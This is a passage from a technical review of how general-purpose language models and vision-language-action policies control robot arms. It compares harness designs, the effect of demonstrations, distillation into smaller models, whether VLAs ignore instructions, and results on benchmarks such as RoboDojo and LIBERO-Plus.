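If a task involves 40 seconds of movement and the model takes 30 seconds per decision, the task takes 640 seconds with 20 decisions and 160 seconds with four. But the model can't correct a mistake until the current movement ends, so a decision that covers more motion carries more risk. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested options ranging from commanding motor torques directly to giving high-level instructions to a pretrained robot policy.

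Robocurve, a company that builds robot benchmarks, tested one of the simpler options, in which GPT-6 Astra sends gripper poses directly to a real arm. Robocurve allowed at most 20 model calls per trial and capped the arm at 25% speed. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials, taking 2.5 minutes on average. On the website of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, Robocurve reports that Claude Fable 5 could also complete simple tasks with the same type of arm.

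*Show-Harness* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model makes even smaller decisions. The model chooses a command such as "move left", and software turns it into a step of 2 or 4 cm. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the robot moved objects such as a banana and a chess piece onto a plate or into a bowl in 89 of 100 trials. Reducing the step to 1 cm raised success at stacking blocks and inserting pegs from 60% to 82%, with no change to the model.

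The model needed to be told what its commands do. When the researchers replaced the direction words with arbitrary symbols and explained each one, it did almost as well as before. Without the explanations, it had to work out the meanings from what happened in the images, and it succeeded in only 1 of 20 trials.

Show-Harness also lets the model issue several steps at once when the target is far away. On the plate tasks, removing this option left success at 96% but required more model calls. Making the model issue several steps every time cut success to 74%. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) also found a benefit from letting the model decide how many steps to take before looking again. On RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, Astra succeeded 15.6% of the time with one gripper pose per decision, 11.4% when it always sent four, and 20.0% when it could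 choose between one and four.

Ge and colleagues' own system, URAI, covers much more motion with each decision. A programming agent, with some guidance from a person, first writes and tests a set of tools. A second model then runs the robot by choosing a tool, filling in the details and reading the result. To put the mug in the sink, the model could make a single pick-and-place call, giving one pixel on the handle and another in the sink. The tool would approach, grasp, carry and release the mug and move the hand away. If the mug slipped, the model could react only after the call ended.

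The researchers tested URAI on five RoboDojo tasks, including pouring, folding clothes and stacking blocks. Four models ran each task five times, both with URAI and by sending gripper targets directly. Two of the models also wrote complete programs in advance, using the same tools as URAI. Before writing a program, they could inspect the scene but not move the robot.

| Method | All five tasks | Without the block-swapping task |
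|---|---|---|
| Gripper targets, four models | 18% of 100 | 22.5% of 80 |
| URAI, same four models | 53% of 100 | 42.5% of 80 |
| Program written beforehand, two models | 24% of 50 | 27.5% of 40 |
| URAI, same two models | 56% of 50 | 47.5% of 40 |

The second column matters because URAI's tools for swapping blocks already contained much of the procedure for that task. URAI solved it in 19 of 20 episodes, while direct control never did. The comparison with prewritten programs is fairer because both methods use the same tools, and letting the model decide after each call also did better there. Five episodes for each model and task are too few to show which tasks benefit most.

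Larger decisions also saved time for three of the four models. With Astra, movement calls fell from 21.0 to 5.6 per episode, and the time fell from 13.8 to 9.4 minutes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash saved only about 5% of its time because it spent longer between movements. These times don't include writing the tools.

URAI's result seems to conflict with the poor results for fixed groups of four poses. The difference is probably that a URAI tool calculates the intermediate poses from depth measurements and checks the whole path before moving, whereas a model that sends four poses has to predict them all itself.

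### Demonstrations in the prompt

A general-purpose model can also use a demonstration in its prompt without being retrained. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested which kinds of information help. In its system, GPT-Policy, Astra used two robot arms to try to unscrew a bottle cap. Astra failed all three trials without a demonstration, succeeded in two of three with a video of a robot doing the task, and succeeded in all three with the video and the recorded movements.

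The model received the video as 13 still frames, which did not show how the arms moved between them. The recording supplied that missing motion as 205 samples of the robot's actions. A video of a person also helped, even though it contained no robot movements. It raised success at picking up a towel from none of three trials to two of three. With three trials per condition, these results show only that such demonstrations can help.

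Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboICL*, varied the number of demonstrations they gave Astra. Each demonstration was a series of records containing an image, the movements that followed and an image of the result. They added the robot's own attempts to the prompt in the same format. On three real tasks (inserting a peg, folding a towel and building a bridge), the average score, which includes partial credit, rose from 14 out of 100 with no demonstrations to 63 with one and 79 with three.

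Even with three demonstrations, the robot completed only two of five peg insertions. It also followed the examples too closely, earning full marks for folding the towel from the demonstrations but only 40 out of 100 for folding a larger one.

### What stays outside the model

The model has no robot training, but the system around it contains a lot of conventional robotics. The model usually sends a target pose, and inverse kinematics finds the joint angles. For two of its robots, GPT-Policy accepts a solution only if the hand would be within 2 mm and about 1° of the requested pose. Other software then times the motion to stay within the joints' speed and acceleration limits, and a controller carries it out. When Astra had to supply the joint angles itself on RoboDojo, its success rate fell from 15.6% to 9.7%. Someone also has to calibrate the cameras, even if the model writes the code that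 converts pixels to positions.

Some reactions have to happen too quickly to involve the model. When Talwar and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B, an open model running on a single workstation, write code to control an arm, they supplied a function that lowers the gripper in small steps and stops when the force changes. A humanoid's balance needs an even faster loop. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that Astra made a humanoid turn and walk in all three trials, but it did so by sending speed commands to the manufacturer's walking controller.

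Software outside the model also enforces safety limits, but it can miss unsafe movements. Talwar and colleagues' software checked that the point between the gripper's fingertips stayed inside a safe area. In two trials, that point stayed inside the area while the model turned the gripper by 90°, which swung the gripper's body towards the arm in one trial and into the table in the other. Cheng and colleagues repeatedly saw their robot's two arms collide. They recommend a separate safety layer that checks both arms' paths together and can stop the arms without waiting for the model.

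### Where step-by-step control struggles

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also tested Astra on eight real robot set-ups without demonstrations. Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 trials of picking up and placing rigid objects, and in none of 11 attempts to insert a plug. It folded cloth in two of four trials on one arm.

Inserting a plug is hard because the important events happen during contact. If a model takes ten seconds to reply, an arm moving at even 1 cm per second would push 10 cm further in that time. The arm therefore has to stop and wait, and the model sees the result only after the plug has jammed. Images also show force poorly, whereas the ready-made module that Graph-as-Policy used for USB-C cables could measure it.

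The assembly tasks in Agent as Policy suit a slow model better, even though the parts fit with less than a millimetre of clearance. The parts stay still while the arm waits, so the agent can lower a pin slightly, check a new image and adjust. Throwing is fast, but a program can set the swing and release time beforehand, so the model doesn't need to make corrections during the throw. Slow replies are therefore mainly a problem when the model has to correct a movement while it is under way.

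Cloth is difficult for a different reason, because the robot has to pinch it in good places. In simulation, the four models using URAI folded a shirt in 3 of 20 episodes, while a person choosing the points for the same tool succeeded in 4 of 5. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 often chose the very tip of a sleeve, where the fingers closed on nothing. On a real robot, Astra folded clothes with URAI in 8 of 10 trials.

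The model can also misjudge whether it has finished. In a simulated task that involved hanging mugs on pegs, Astra treated a mug as hung because its handle overlapped a peg in the image. The peg had not gone through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table.

A second view can prevent such mistakes. When Astra had only one arm to put a flower in a vase, the vase's opening was outside the wrist camera's view and the attempt failed. On a two-armed robot, Astra pointed the free arm's camera at the opening and then completed the task.

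Extra attempts help less on real robots than in simulation. With ten times the usual number of steps in simulation, Astra's success rate on RoboDojo roughly tripled because it could keep correcting its mistakes. A real robot can trigger its own safety stop if it keeps pressing a plug against a socket, and it can't retry a task with a mug it has broken.

### Training a smaller model to do the same job

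A successful run by a large model can become training data for a smaller one. The Agent as Policy researchers collected 5,658 successful runs by Astra in simulation and used them to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. They then tested it on tasks that were not in the training data:

| Simulated benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.6 before training | Qwen3.6 after training |
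|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 70.6% | 0.8% | 57.5% |
| RoboTwin | 82.5% | 8.3% | 62.3% |

The smaller model learned to look, write code, move and check the result, so most of this behaviour doesn't require the largest models. However, it had been trained on robot tasks, and its results come only from simulation. A newer open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, scored 33.7% and 48.0% without this training. It also packed four objects into a box in all five real-world trials, taking 9.7 minutes on average compared with 6.9 for Astra.

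A much smaller model can work if each decision is simple enough. Chen and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 164 demonstrations to choose Show-Harness's small steps. It succeeded in 86 of 100 trials on the same plate and bowl tasks, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 89.

Talwar and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B written instructions for similar tasks, without any training. It completed 30 of 45 trials with children's toys without help, taking from 3.4 to over 60 minutes. The model could be slow to correct a mistake. In one trial, it mistook a rectangular hole for a square one and kept pushing a cube into it with increasing force until the arm shut itself off. When the researchers rearranged the toys after a success and had the model repeat the task in the same session, it took about half as long because it could reuse its measurements and programs.

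## What the language model contributes to a policy that outputs actions

GPT-6 Astra had no robot training, so whatever it contributed to controlling an arm came from its general training. A VLA's success is harder to explain. If π0.5 puts a mug in the sink, that could be due to the language model, the image encoder, the robot demonstrations or the motion generator, and a success rate doesn't show how much each contributed. Researchers have therefore changed one part at a time, and the instruction is the easiest to change.

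### Changing the instruction

Most of these tests build on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks, where good VLAs succeed more than 95% of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that each LIBERO test repeats a training task with the same instruction, objects and goal, and only the starting positions change slightly.

In one example, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the instruction was just "xxx", the robot still reached for the dressing and tried to put it in the basket. When the bottle was missing, the gripper closed on the air where the bottle usually stood. When alphabet soup was there instead, the robot took the soup.

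*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests ten policies under seven kinds of change to the LIBERO tasks. The table gives success rates for π0 and for OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
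| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% |

Across the ten policies, rewording the instruction lowered success by 25 points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. To test whether this was because the policies understood the new wording, Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the suite that varies the objects, and clearly worse only on the suite of long tasks. Blacking out the cameras brought success close to zero. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object.

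A high score on reworded instructions is therefore hard to interpret, because a policy that ignores the words would get one too. Newer policies show the same split. *From Pixels to Actions* (Fan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) lists LIBERO-PRO results in which π0.5 succeeds 95.8% of the time with a reworded instruction and 0.8% with a changed task. The paper's own policy, NEO-VLA, scores 98.0% and 6.3%. Language may not explain all the failures on changed tasks. Moving the objects while keeping the task the same cut success to 20.8% for π0.5 and 3.0% for NEO-VLA, so these policies also have trouble with unfamiliar movements.

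### How one task per scene teaches a policy to ignore the words

Suppose a training set always pairs the same scene with the same instruction. A policy can then work out the task from the image. In terms of the training loss, the average cost of ignoring the instruction is

$$H(A \mid O) - H(A \mid O, L)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about the next action $A$, given the observation $O$ alone or the observation and the instruction $L$. If a counter with a mug and a sponge always comes with "put the mug in the sink", the two terms are equal and the cost is zero. Nothing in the training pushes the policy to use the words.

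Now suppose the instruction names the sponge in half the demonstrations at that counter. A policy that ignores the instruction can give the correct first movement a probability of at most 0.5 on average, so training now penalises it. But once the hand is moving towards the sponge, the images again show which task it is, and the policy can do without the instruction for the rest of the demonstration. The policy therefore probably learns very little about language from most time steps in a robot recording.

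The LIBERO results therefore reflect the training data more than they reflect VLAs in general. RT-2 could carry objects to symbols that never appeared in its robot data, which it could hardly have done if it ignored the request. A high score on standard LIBERO also doesn't require a language model of any size. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* cites a policy called MINERVA that reaches 95.1% with 0.54 million parameters, about 1/13,000 as many as OpenVLA.

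### Does a better VLM make a better policy?

If a policy depends on its VLM's knowledge, a more capable VLM should produce a better policy. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this by turning nine VLMs into policies in the same way. They added one token to the input and used a small network to turn the VLM's final features for that token into an action chunk. These additions made up less than 1% of each policy. Every policy received one camera image and the instruction, but not the robot's joint readings.

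The researchers trained and tested each policy in three simulators. The CALVIN score is the average number of tasks a policy completes in a row, out of five.

| VLM | Parameters | CALVIN | SimplerEnv | LIBERO, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| PaliGemma | 2.9 billion | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
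| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine VLMs, was the best on SimplerEnv and the worst on CALVIN. The largest was not the best on any benchmark. VLMs that scored higher at answering questions about images tended to do better on CALVIN, but those scores showed no clear relationship with results on the other two benchmarks. SimplerEnv has only 96 trials per policy, so a gap of a few points there means little.

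Some pretraining is still essential, since policies that started from random weights collapsed on CALVIN and SimplerEnv. The motion generator mattered less than in CogACT, where a better one added ten points. When π0 was retrained on the same inputs, it completed 3.51 tasks in a row on average on CALVIN, the same as a small network attached to PaliGemma, the VLM that π0 uses.

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL further in skills that seem relevant to robots. Training on RoboPoint's data improved its pointing by about 20%, and training on questions about robot recordings improved its score on similar questions by 60%. None of the policies built on these retrained models beat the one built on the original model on CALVIN, and most were slightly worse. Accurate pointing is still useful when separate software turns the point into a grasp, but it did not help when the same network had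 to produce the movement.

#### The image encoder matters more than expected

Freezing the image encoder while the rest of the policy learned cut Qwen2.5-VL-3B's CALVIN score from 3.86 to 2.86, and PaliGemma's from 3.51 to 0.50. Freezing the word embeddings, the table that gives each token its initial vector, changed each score by about 0.02 or less. The layers that process those vectors, which make up most of the language model, kept learning in both tests, so the results don't show that language is dispensable.

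One possible explanation is that the encoders had seen few simulated images. To check, the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict action tokens from photographs of real robots, then built a policy with the encoder frozen. The policy succeeded 27.6% of the time on SimplerEnv without this extra training, 28.0% when only the language model had learned from the action tokens, and 45.7% when the encoder had been free to learn from them. The encoder had apparently been missing visual information that is needed for movement but not for answering questions about photographs. For the mug, this might be the exact angle of the handle.

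### Choosing better lessons for the VLM

*EmbodiedMidtrain* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that extra training can help if the examples are well chosen. The researchers trained a simple classifier, using a VLM's own features, to tell robot data from ordinary VLM training data. They used it to score a large pool of image-and-text examples by how closely they resembled robot data, then trained the VLM further on the highest-scoring examples. A question about where objects are in a room tends to score high, while one about the title on a book cover tends to score low.

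| InternVL3.5-1B as the starting VLM | CALVIN | SimplerEnv | LIBERO, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 3.17 | 36.5% | 39.0% |
| Extra training on random examples | 3.40 | 43.8% | 48.4% |
| Extra training on selected examples | 3.71 | 56.3% | 54.2% |

Randomly chosen examples from the pool produced between 37% and 62% of the improvement, depending on the simulator, so selection accounts for only part of it. On a real robot arm, the selected examples raised the success rate from 54% to 72% over five tasks with ten trials each.

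This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that robot-related lessons don't help. The results may differ because Du and colleagues used a broader mixture. They drew on eight sources, including ordinary captions, while most of Zhang and colleagues' lessons came from one narrow dataset. A broad mixture also did the least harm in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Comparing scores between the two papers is risky, too. Du and colleagues followed the same procedure for building policies, but their unmodified Qwen3-VL-2B scored 3.21 on CALVIN, compared with 4.14 in Zhang and colleagues' study, and reached only 3.58 after the extra training.

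### NEO-VLA and the cost of forgetting

If the image encoder is the weak point, one option is to remove it. NEO-VLA cuts each image into patches and feeds them almost directly into a 2-billion-parameter language backbone, which processes pixels and words together from the first layer. An action expert takes input from several of the backbone's layers.

Fan and colleagues compared this backbone with two ordinary VLMs, using the same action expert design and the same robot data. With the backbone frozen, the policy succeeded on 90.9% of LIBERO trials, compared with 79.5% for Qwen3-VL-2B and 84.5% for Gemma-3-4B. Training the whole network narrowed the gap, with success rates of 95.3% for this backbone, 90.8% for Qwen and 91.0% for Gemma. The three backbones also differ in their earlier training, so the missing encoder may not be the only reason for the gap.

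The results also depended on which layers the expert read from. With a frozen backbone, reading from 28 layers spread across all 40 gave 90.9%, compared with 86.7% for the last 28. The early layers probably keep fine spatial detail that later ones lose.

The last stage of training provided a more direct test of what the VLM contributes. In that stage, one version of NEO-VLA trained on general image-and-text questions alongside the robot data, and another trained on robot actions alone. The researchers trained both in tidy scenes and tested them in randomised ones on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. The version with mixed data succeeded 69.4% of the time, compared with 10.7% for the version trained on actions alone, which had also lost the ability to write valid text.

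Knowledge insulation is meant to prevent this kind of damage. The result can be consistent with Zhang and colleagues' findings, because a policy can perform much worse when its VLM loses its general abilities, even if improving those abilities beyond a certain level does little for control. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss was due to language, because the general examples taught both language and vision.

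### Starting from video instead

A world-action model is a policy built on video prediction that forecasts future images together with actions. It usually starts from a video generator rather than a VLM. Kadam and Parsa relay the main argument for the switch, which is that a VLM has learned about objects from images and text, but a VLA learns physics only from robot actions. Video contains many examples of things being lifted, poured and dropped.

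Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, illustrate the difference with two requests. A VLA can move a drinks can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because its VLM can recognise the singer and the robot data includes moving things. It can't untie a shoelace if nobody has demonstrated that. Their model, DreamZero, treats the problem as

$$p(o', a \mid o, \ell, q) = p(o' \mid o, \ell, q)\; p(a \mid o, o', q)$$

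Here $o$ is what the robot has observed so far, $\ell$ the instruction, $q$ the joint state, $o'$ the future video and $a$ the actions. The first factor predicts what should happen, and the second predicts the actions that would make it happen. For the mug, the predicted video might be a short clip of the gripper closing around the handle. DreamZero learns both factors in one network. After each chunk of actions, it replaces the predicted frames with real ones, so errors in the video don't build up.

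In tests on real robots with new tasks and surroundings, DreamZero made more than twice as much progress on average as leading VLAs. It could also learn from video without motor commands. Training on 12 minutes of video of people doing tasks, or 20 minutes of video of another robot, improved its progress on unseen tasks by over 42% in relative terms. But the comparison with VLAs doesn't isolate the effect of video pretraining, because DreamZero has 14 billion parameters, several times as many as π0.5. Video generation is also slow, and DreamZero needed a 38-fold speed-up to produce action chunks at 7 Hz.

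World-action models haven't clearly outperformed VLAs on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its world-action model scores 87.8% without large-scale pretraining on robot data, 2.1 points above π0.5. But NEO-VLA scores 89.7%, and *GreenWAM* (2026) reports that Fast-WAM, an earlier world-action model, falls from 97.6% on LIBERO to 49.1% on LIBERO-Plus. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), a VLA from Physical Intelligence had the highest average under six kinds of change, at 85.3%, while the world-action model Cosmos Policy reached a provisional 80.5%. *StarVLA-α* (2026) attributes its model's robustness to a strong VLM.

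Success rates may miss some differences between policies. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) finds that world-action models often make more progress towards the target object and disturb other objects less, though the evidence is correlational and comes from simulation.

#### Separating the starting model from the training

VLAs and world-action models usually differ in two ways at once. They start from different pretrained models, and only the world-action model has to predict the future during training. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, separated the two. Their policies learn to predict a compact description of a later camera image, rather than generating the image, and the loss is

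$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} + \lambda\,\big[1 - \cos(\hat g, g)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$ is the usual action loss, $g$ is a frozen network's encoding of the recorded future and $\hat g$ is the policy's prediction of it. The software discards the prediction component after training, so the robot runs no slower.

| Starting model | Action loss only | With future prediction |
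|---|---|---|
| Image generator (Ovis-U1) | 61.4% | 80.0% |
| VLM (Qwen3.5-2B) | 77.0% | 81.1% |

These are success rates on 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. The VLM policy led by 16 points when both policies were trained with the action loss alone, but by only one point when both also learned to predict the future. Much of the apparent advantage of one kind of pretraining may therefore come from the training objective. The two policies also differ in architecture, and Yu and colleagues say their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

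Some kind of pretraining was still important. A policy based on a video generator succeeded 97.5% of the time on ordinary LIBERO, but only 71.2% when it started from random weights instead of pretrained ones. A policy built on DINOv2, an image encoder that takes no text, received the instruction only through its action expert and reached 70.4% on LIBERO-Plus.

When the wording changed, the policy built on the VLM scored 71.7%, the lowest of the three main versions. The version built on the image generator scored 84.8%, and the one built on a video generator scored 92.6%. The VLM policy may have been weaker at language, or it may have relied more on the wording, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

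All of these policies use some language. DreamZero, for example, receives its instruction through a text encoder. The two families are also merging. *World Pilot* (2026) feeds a world-action model's predictions into a VLA, much as π0.7 receives generated images of its next goal.

### An audit of 105 papers

In an August 2026 review, Guo and colleagues asked what language does in embodied agents generally and whether the published experiments support the claims about it. They distinguish five roles for language, and it can play several in one system.

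| Role | What language does | Example with the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Sets or revises the task | ViLaIn writes the goal that the mug is in the sink |
| Embodied representation | Makes the state of the scene or robot available | VLMaps records where the sink is |
| Action orchestration | Chooses and orders existing abilities | SayCan selects "find the mug" |
| Grounding regulation | Uses new evidence to change later behaviour | Inner Monologue reports a missed grasp, and the planner retries |
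| Execution coupling | Supplies something used to produce the movement | RT-2 generates action tokens from the instruction |

They then looked for five kinds of evidence. All 105 papers showed a path from the language to some part of the robot system that used it, which was a condition for inclusion. In 97, the researchers changed the language-derived content or its connection to the robot and reported an effect on behaviour. In 85, a matched comparison ruled out the main alternative explanation for the claimed role. In 76, the content was checked against the actual scene or a physical constraint.

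The least common kind of evidence, found in 28.6% of the papers, was an observed outcome changing a later attempt. Even this doesn't establish recovery, since the later attempt may also fail. A robot that drops a mug, writes a better plan and then repeats the same grasp has not corrected its behaviour.

These percentages describe only the papers Guo and colleagues selected to cover a range of mechanisms, not the whole field. One author led the coding and discussed difficult cases with the others, so there is no measure of how often independent coders would agree. The audit covers only what the papers reported.

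The audit's most relevant argument for VLAs is that language closer to the motors isn't necessarily better grounded. RT-2's instruction directly influences its motor commands, but its success also depends on its robot data and visual training. CogACT's gain from a better motion generator isn't evidence of how well it used language. SayCan's language model is much further from the motors, but its contribution is easier to check because its scores are separate from the value functions. RT-H's comparison of motion phrases with arbitrary class numbers is a similar check on language closer to the movement.

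## Comparing the arrangements on success, speed, data and cost

Most of the success rates so far come from different robots and tasks, so they can't show which arrangement works best. A few studies have run several arrangements on the same tasks.

### High-level and low-level commands

*EmbodiedBench* (2025) tests 19 multimodal models on 1,128 tasks in four environments. In the high-level tasks, such as household chores, a model chooses steps like "pick up the mug". In the low-level tasks, which cover navigation and manipulation, it chooses the small movements that make up such a step.

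*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in newer models. When the models chose each hand movement themselves, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of attempts at 40 LIBERO tasks. The same models succeeded substantially more often when they supervised MolmoAct, a VLA whose proposed actions they could accept, edit or replace.

However, every supervised version did worse than MolmoAct alone. Claude Mythos Preview reduced performance more than two weaker Claude models did because it overrode good actions too often. Supervision helped only on three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone, and only when the stronger models provided it. This fits the Pigey results, where the planner helped most on tasks that the action models couldn't do alone.

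### RoboDojo: trained policies against GPT-6 Astra

The largest comparison uses RoboDojo, the simulated tasks for a two-armed robot that appeared in several of the GPT-6 Astra studies. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the 42 tasks into five groups. In four of them, trained policies can learn from 100 demonstrations of each task. The fifth, open instructions, has no demonstrations and requires policies to use familiar skills for new goals. A full evaluation runs every task 50 times and weights the five groups equally.

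In July 2026, the best of 30 trained policies succeeded 8.8% of the time. By 10 September, a policy called DM0.5 had reached 19.3%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, then tested GPT-6 Astra through a harness, the software that connects a model to a robot. Astra used three camera images to set target poses for the grippers, and a conventional planner moved the arms. Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time, more than any of the 40 trained policies then on the leaderboard.

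| Task group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% | 87.8% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 64.0% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% | 74.3% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 74.3% |
| Open instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 79.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 76.0% |

The experts steered the simulated robot by virtual reality, and each had over 1,000 hours of practice. Both machines are far behind them.

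Astra's overall lead depends on the group without demonstrations. DM0.5 leads on the average of the other four groups, with 23.7% to Astra's 20.4%. The inputs were also unequal, because the trained policies had demonstrations, which Astra lacked, but only Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring stages. The harness alone can't explain Astra's result, since GPT-5.5 succeeded only 0.9% of the time with the same harness.

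The averages hide much larger differences on individual tasks:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes | 0% | 59.3% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |

Astra did best on tasks where the robot had to work out what to do, but the trained policies did better when the movement was difficult. In a task based on mahjong, for example, Astra could pick the right tile but never completed the task, while the best trained policy succeeded 90% of the time. When other researchers showed Astra a demonstration, it copied the hand-over between the robot's arms, a step it had previously missed, but then knocked over the row of tiles on the last push.

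#### When the scene changes

RoboDojo tests the 12 tasks in the "unfamiliar scenes" group both in ordinary scenes and in randomised ones, which change the background, lighting, target objects and clutter. Using the public leaderboard, Ge and colleagues report that trained policies keep a median of 12 to 16% of their success in randomised scenes, while Astra keeps 87%. Since Astra averages 30.5% on these tasks, its success would be about 33% in ordinary scenes and 28% in randomised ones.

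The RoboDojo paper's July results are consistent with this for trained policies. The median policy kept about 10% of its score, which includes partial credit. The policy with the best overall average at the time fell from 22.0 points to 1.6, while Spatial Forcing, a version of π0.5 with better 3D understanding, fell from 21.3 to 7.0.

The training data partly explains the gap. The demonstrations for these tasks came from ordinary scenes, and the only recordings of randomised scenes were 100 additional ones of unrelated pick-and-place movements. Astra had no demonstrations to overfit to. More varied demonstrations might therefore narrow the gap. Percentage drops are also a poor measure for the weakest policies, since a fall from 0.06 points to 0.01 is an 83% drop but a difference of only 0.05 points.

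#### The same model in a better harness

*JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) kept Astra but changed the harness, the software around it. The new harness keeps every image from the attempt and stops each movement after about 0.8 seconds so that Astra can look again. It also reports how far the fingers actually closed, estimates depth from the camera images, and lets Astra write code to calculate positions. On 111 episodes covering all 42 tasks, these changes raised the average score from 29.7 to 50.3 out of 100. The precision score rose from 12.7 to 29.1, so the original harness caused some of Astra's apparent clumsiness.

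The improvement roughly doubled the cost per success, from about $14 to $29. With the image history alone, an episode cost at least $3.76 and 27.1% of episodes succeeded. The final version cost at least $12.53 per episode and succeeded 43.3% of the time. The cheaper version might be better for someone who can tell when an attempt has failed and can safely try again.

#### Programs, tools and mixed control

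Ge and colleagues' results on five RoboDojo tasks add two more arrangements to the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 60% of episodes when it called ready-made tools one at a time, 32% when it set gripper targets itself, and 24% when it wrote a complete program in advance. The best trained policy on the leaderboard averaged 58.1%. Without the block-swapping task, which favoured the tools, the trained policy leads the tool-calling method by 63% to 55%. The Claude results come from only 25 episodes per method, and the trained policy ran under the leaderboard's own rules.

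A general-purpose model can also share control with a trained policy. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* reports 48% success on a subset of RoboDojo when Astra worked with π0.5. The combination used 625 million tokens over 50 episodes, 45% fewer than when Astra controlled the robot alone.

All of these RoboDojo results come from simulation. The benchmark also has 18 tasks for real robots. In July, π0.5 was the best of the trained policies on these tasks, at 12.8%, while human operators succeeded every time. Astra has no official result because Zhang and colleagues stopped testing it after its unsafe movements damaged hardware.

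### Using the language model only before deployment

A large model that is capable but slow can prepare a smaller policy, which then controls the robot without it. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested this in a simulation with two robot arms and a gift box. One task was to remove the lid without disturbing the box. The other was to open the box and move a particular block to a tray.

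A general-purpose model first wrote control programs with privileged access, meaning they could read simulator data that a real robot's cameras wouldn't supply, such as exact object positions and contact forces. The programs could send only ordinary robot commands, so they couldn't move objects directly. They succeeded in 96.7% of 2,048 varied starting arrangements.

The researchers then trained π0.5 on 1,000 successful runs, giving it only the camera images and the robot's joint readings. Its success rate rose from 0% to 53%, and was 55% with object positions, appearances and physics that it hadn't seen in training. Much of the drop from 96.7% presumably comes from having to find the objects in images.

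The trained π0.5 matched the success rate of Claude Opus 5.5 controlling the arms step by step. It was also about 14 times faster, taking about two minutes per task compared with Claude's 29. Those two minutes don't include the time needed to build the simulation, write the programs and train π0.5, so the speed advantage matters most for a task that the robot will repeat.

For the mug, a language model could write a program that reads the mug's exact position, run it with thousands of simulated mugs and sinks, and use the recordings to train π0.5. Nobody would have to steer a robot through the task. But π0.5 had already learned from a lot of real robot data, and the gift-box experiment tested only two tasks and didn't use a real robot.

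### Which constraint favours which arrangement

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. The times and costs are typical values from particular systems and would change with the model and hardware.

| Arrangement | Robot data needed | Decision time | Running cost | What a person can inspect | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing from a list of skills | Enough to train each skill | Seconds per skill | Several model calls per task | The plan, and sometimes the score for each skill | A skill is missing or keeps failing |
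| Writing a problem for a planner | None for planning, but the skills may need some | Seconds to minutes before moving | A few model calls and a search | The stated facts, goal and plan | A valid plan for the wrong scene |
| Interpreting the scene | Little or none if conventional software moves the arm | Seconds per look | One model call per look | The description or marked point | A correct point but a failed grasp |
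| Writing a program in advance | None beyond what the supplied functions need | No wait for the coding model | Very low after preparation | The code | A situation that the code doesn't cover |
| Supplying the objective | Practice, often in simulation | 0.2 seconds or less | Low after any training | The reward or constraints, if written as code | A high score without finishing the task |
| VLA | Often thousands of hours, plus task demonstrations | About 0.1 seconds per chunk | A GPU | Very little before the robot moves | An unfamiliar scene or an ignored instruction |
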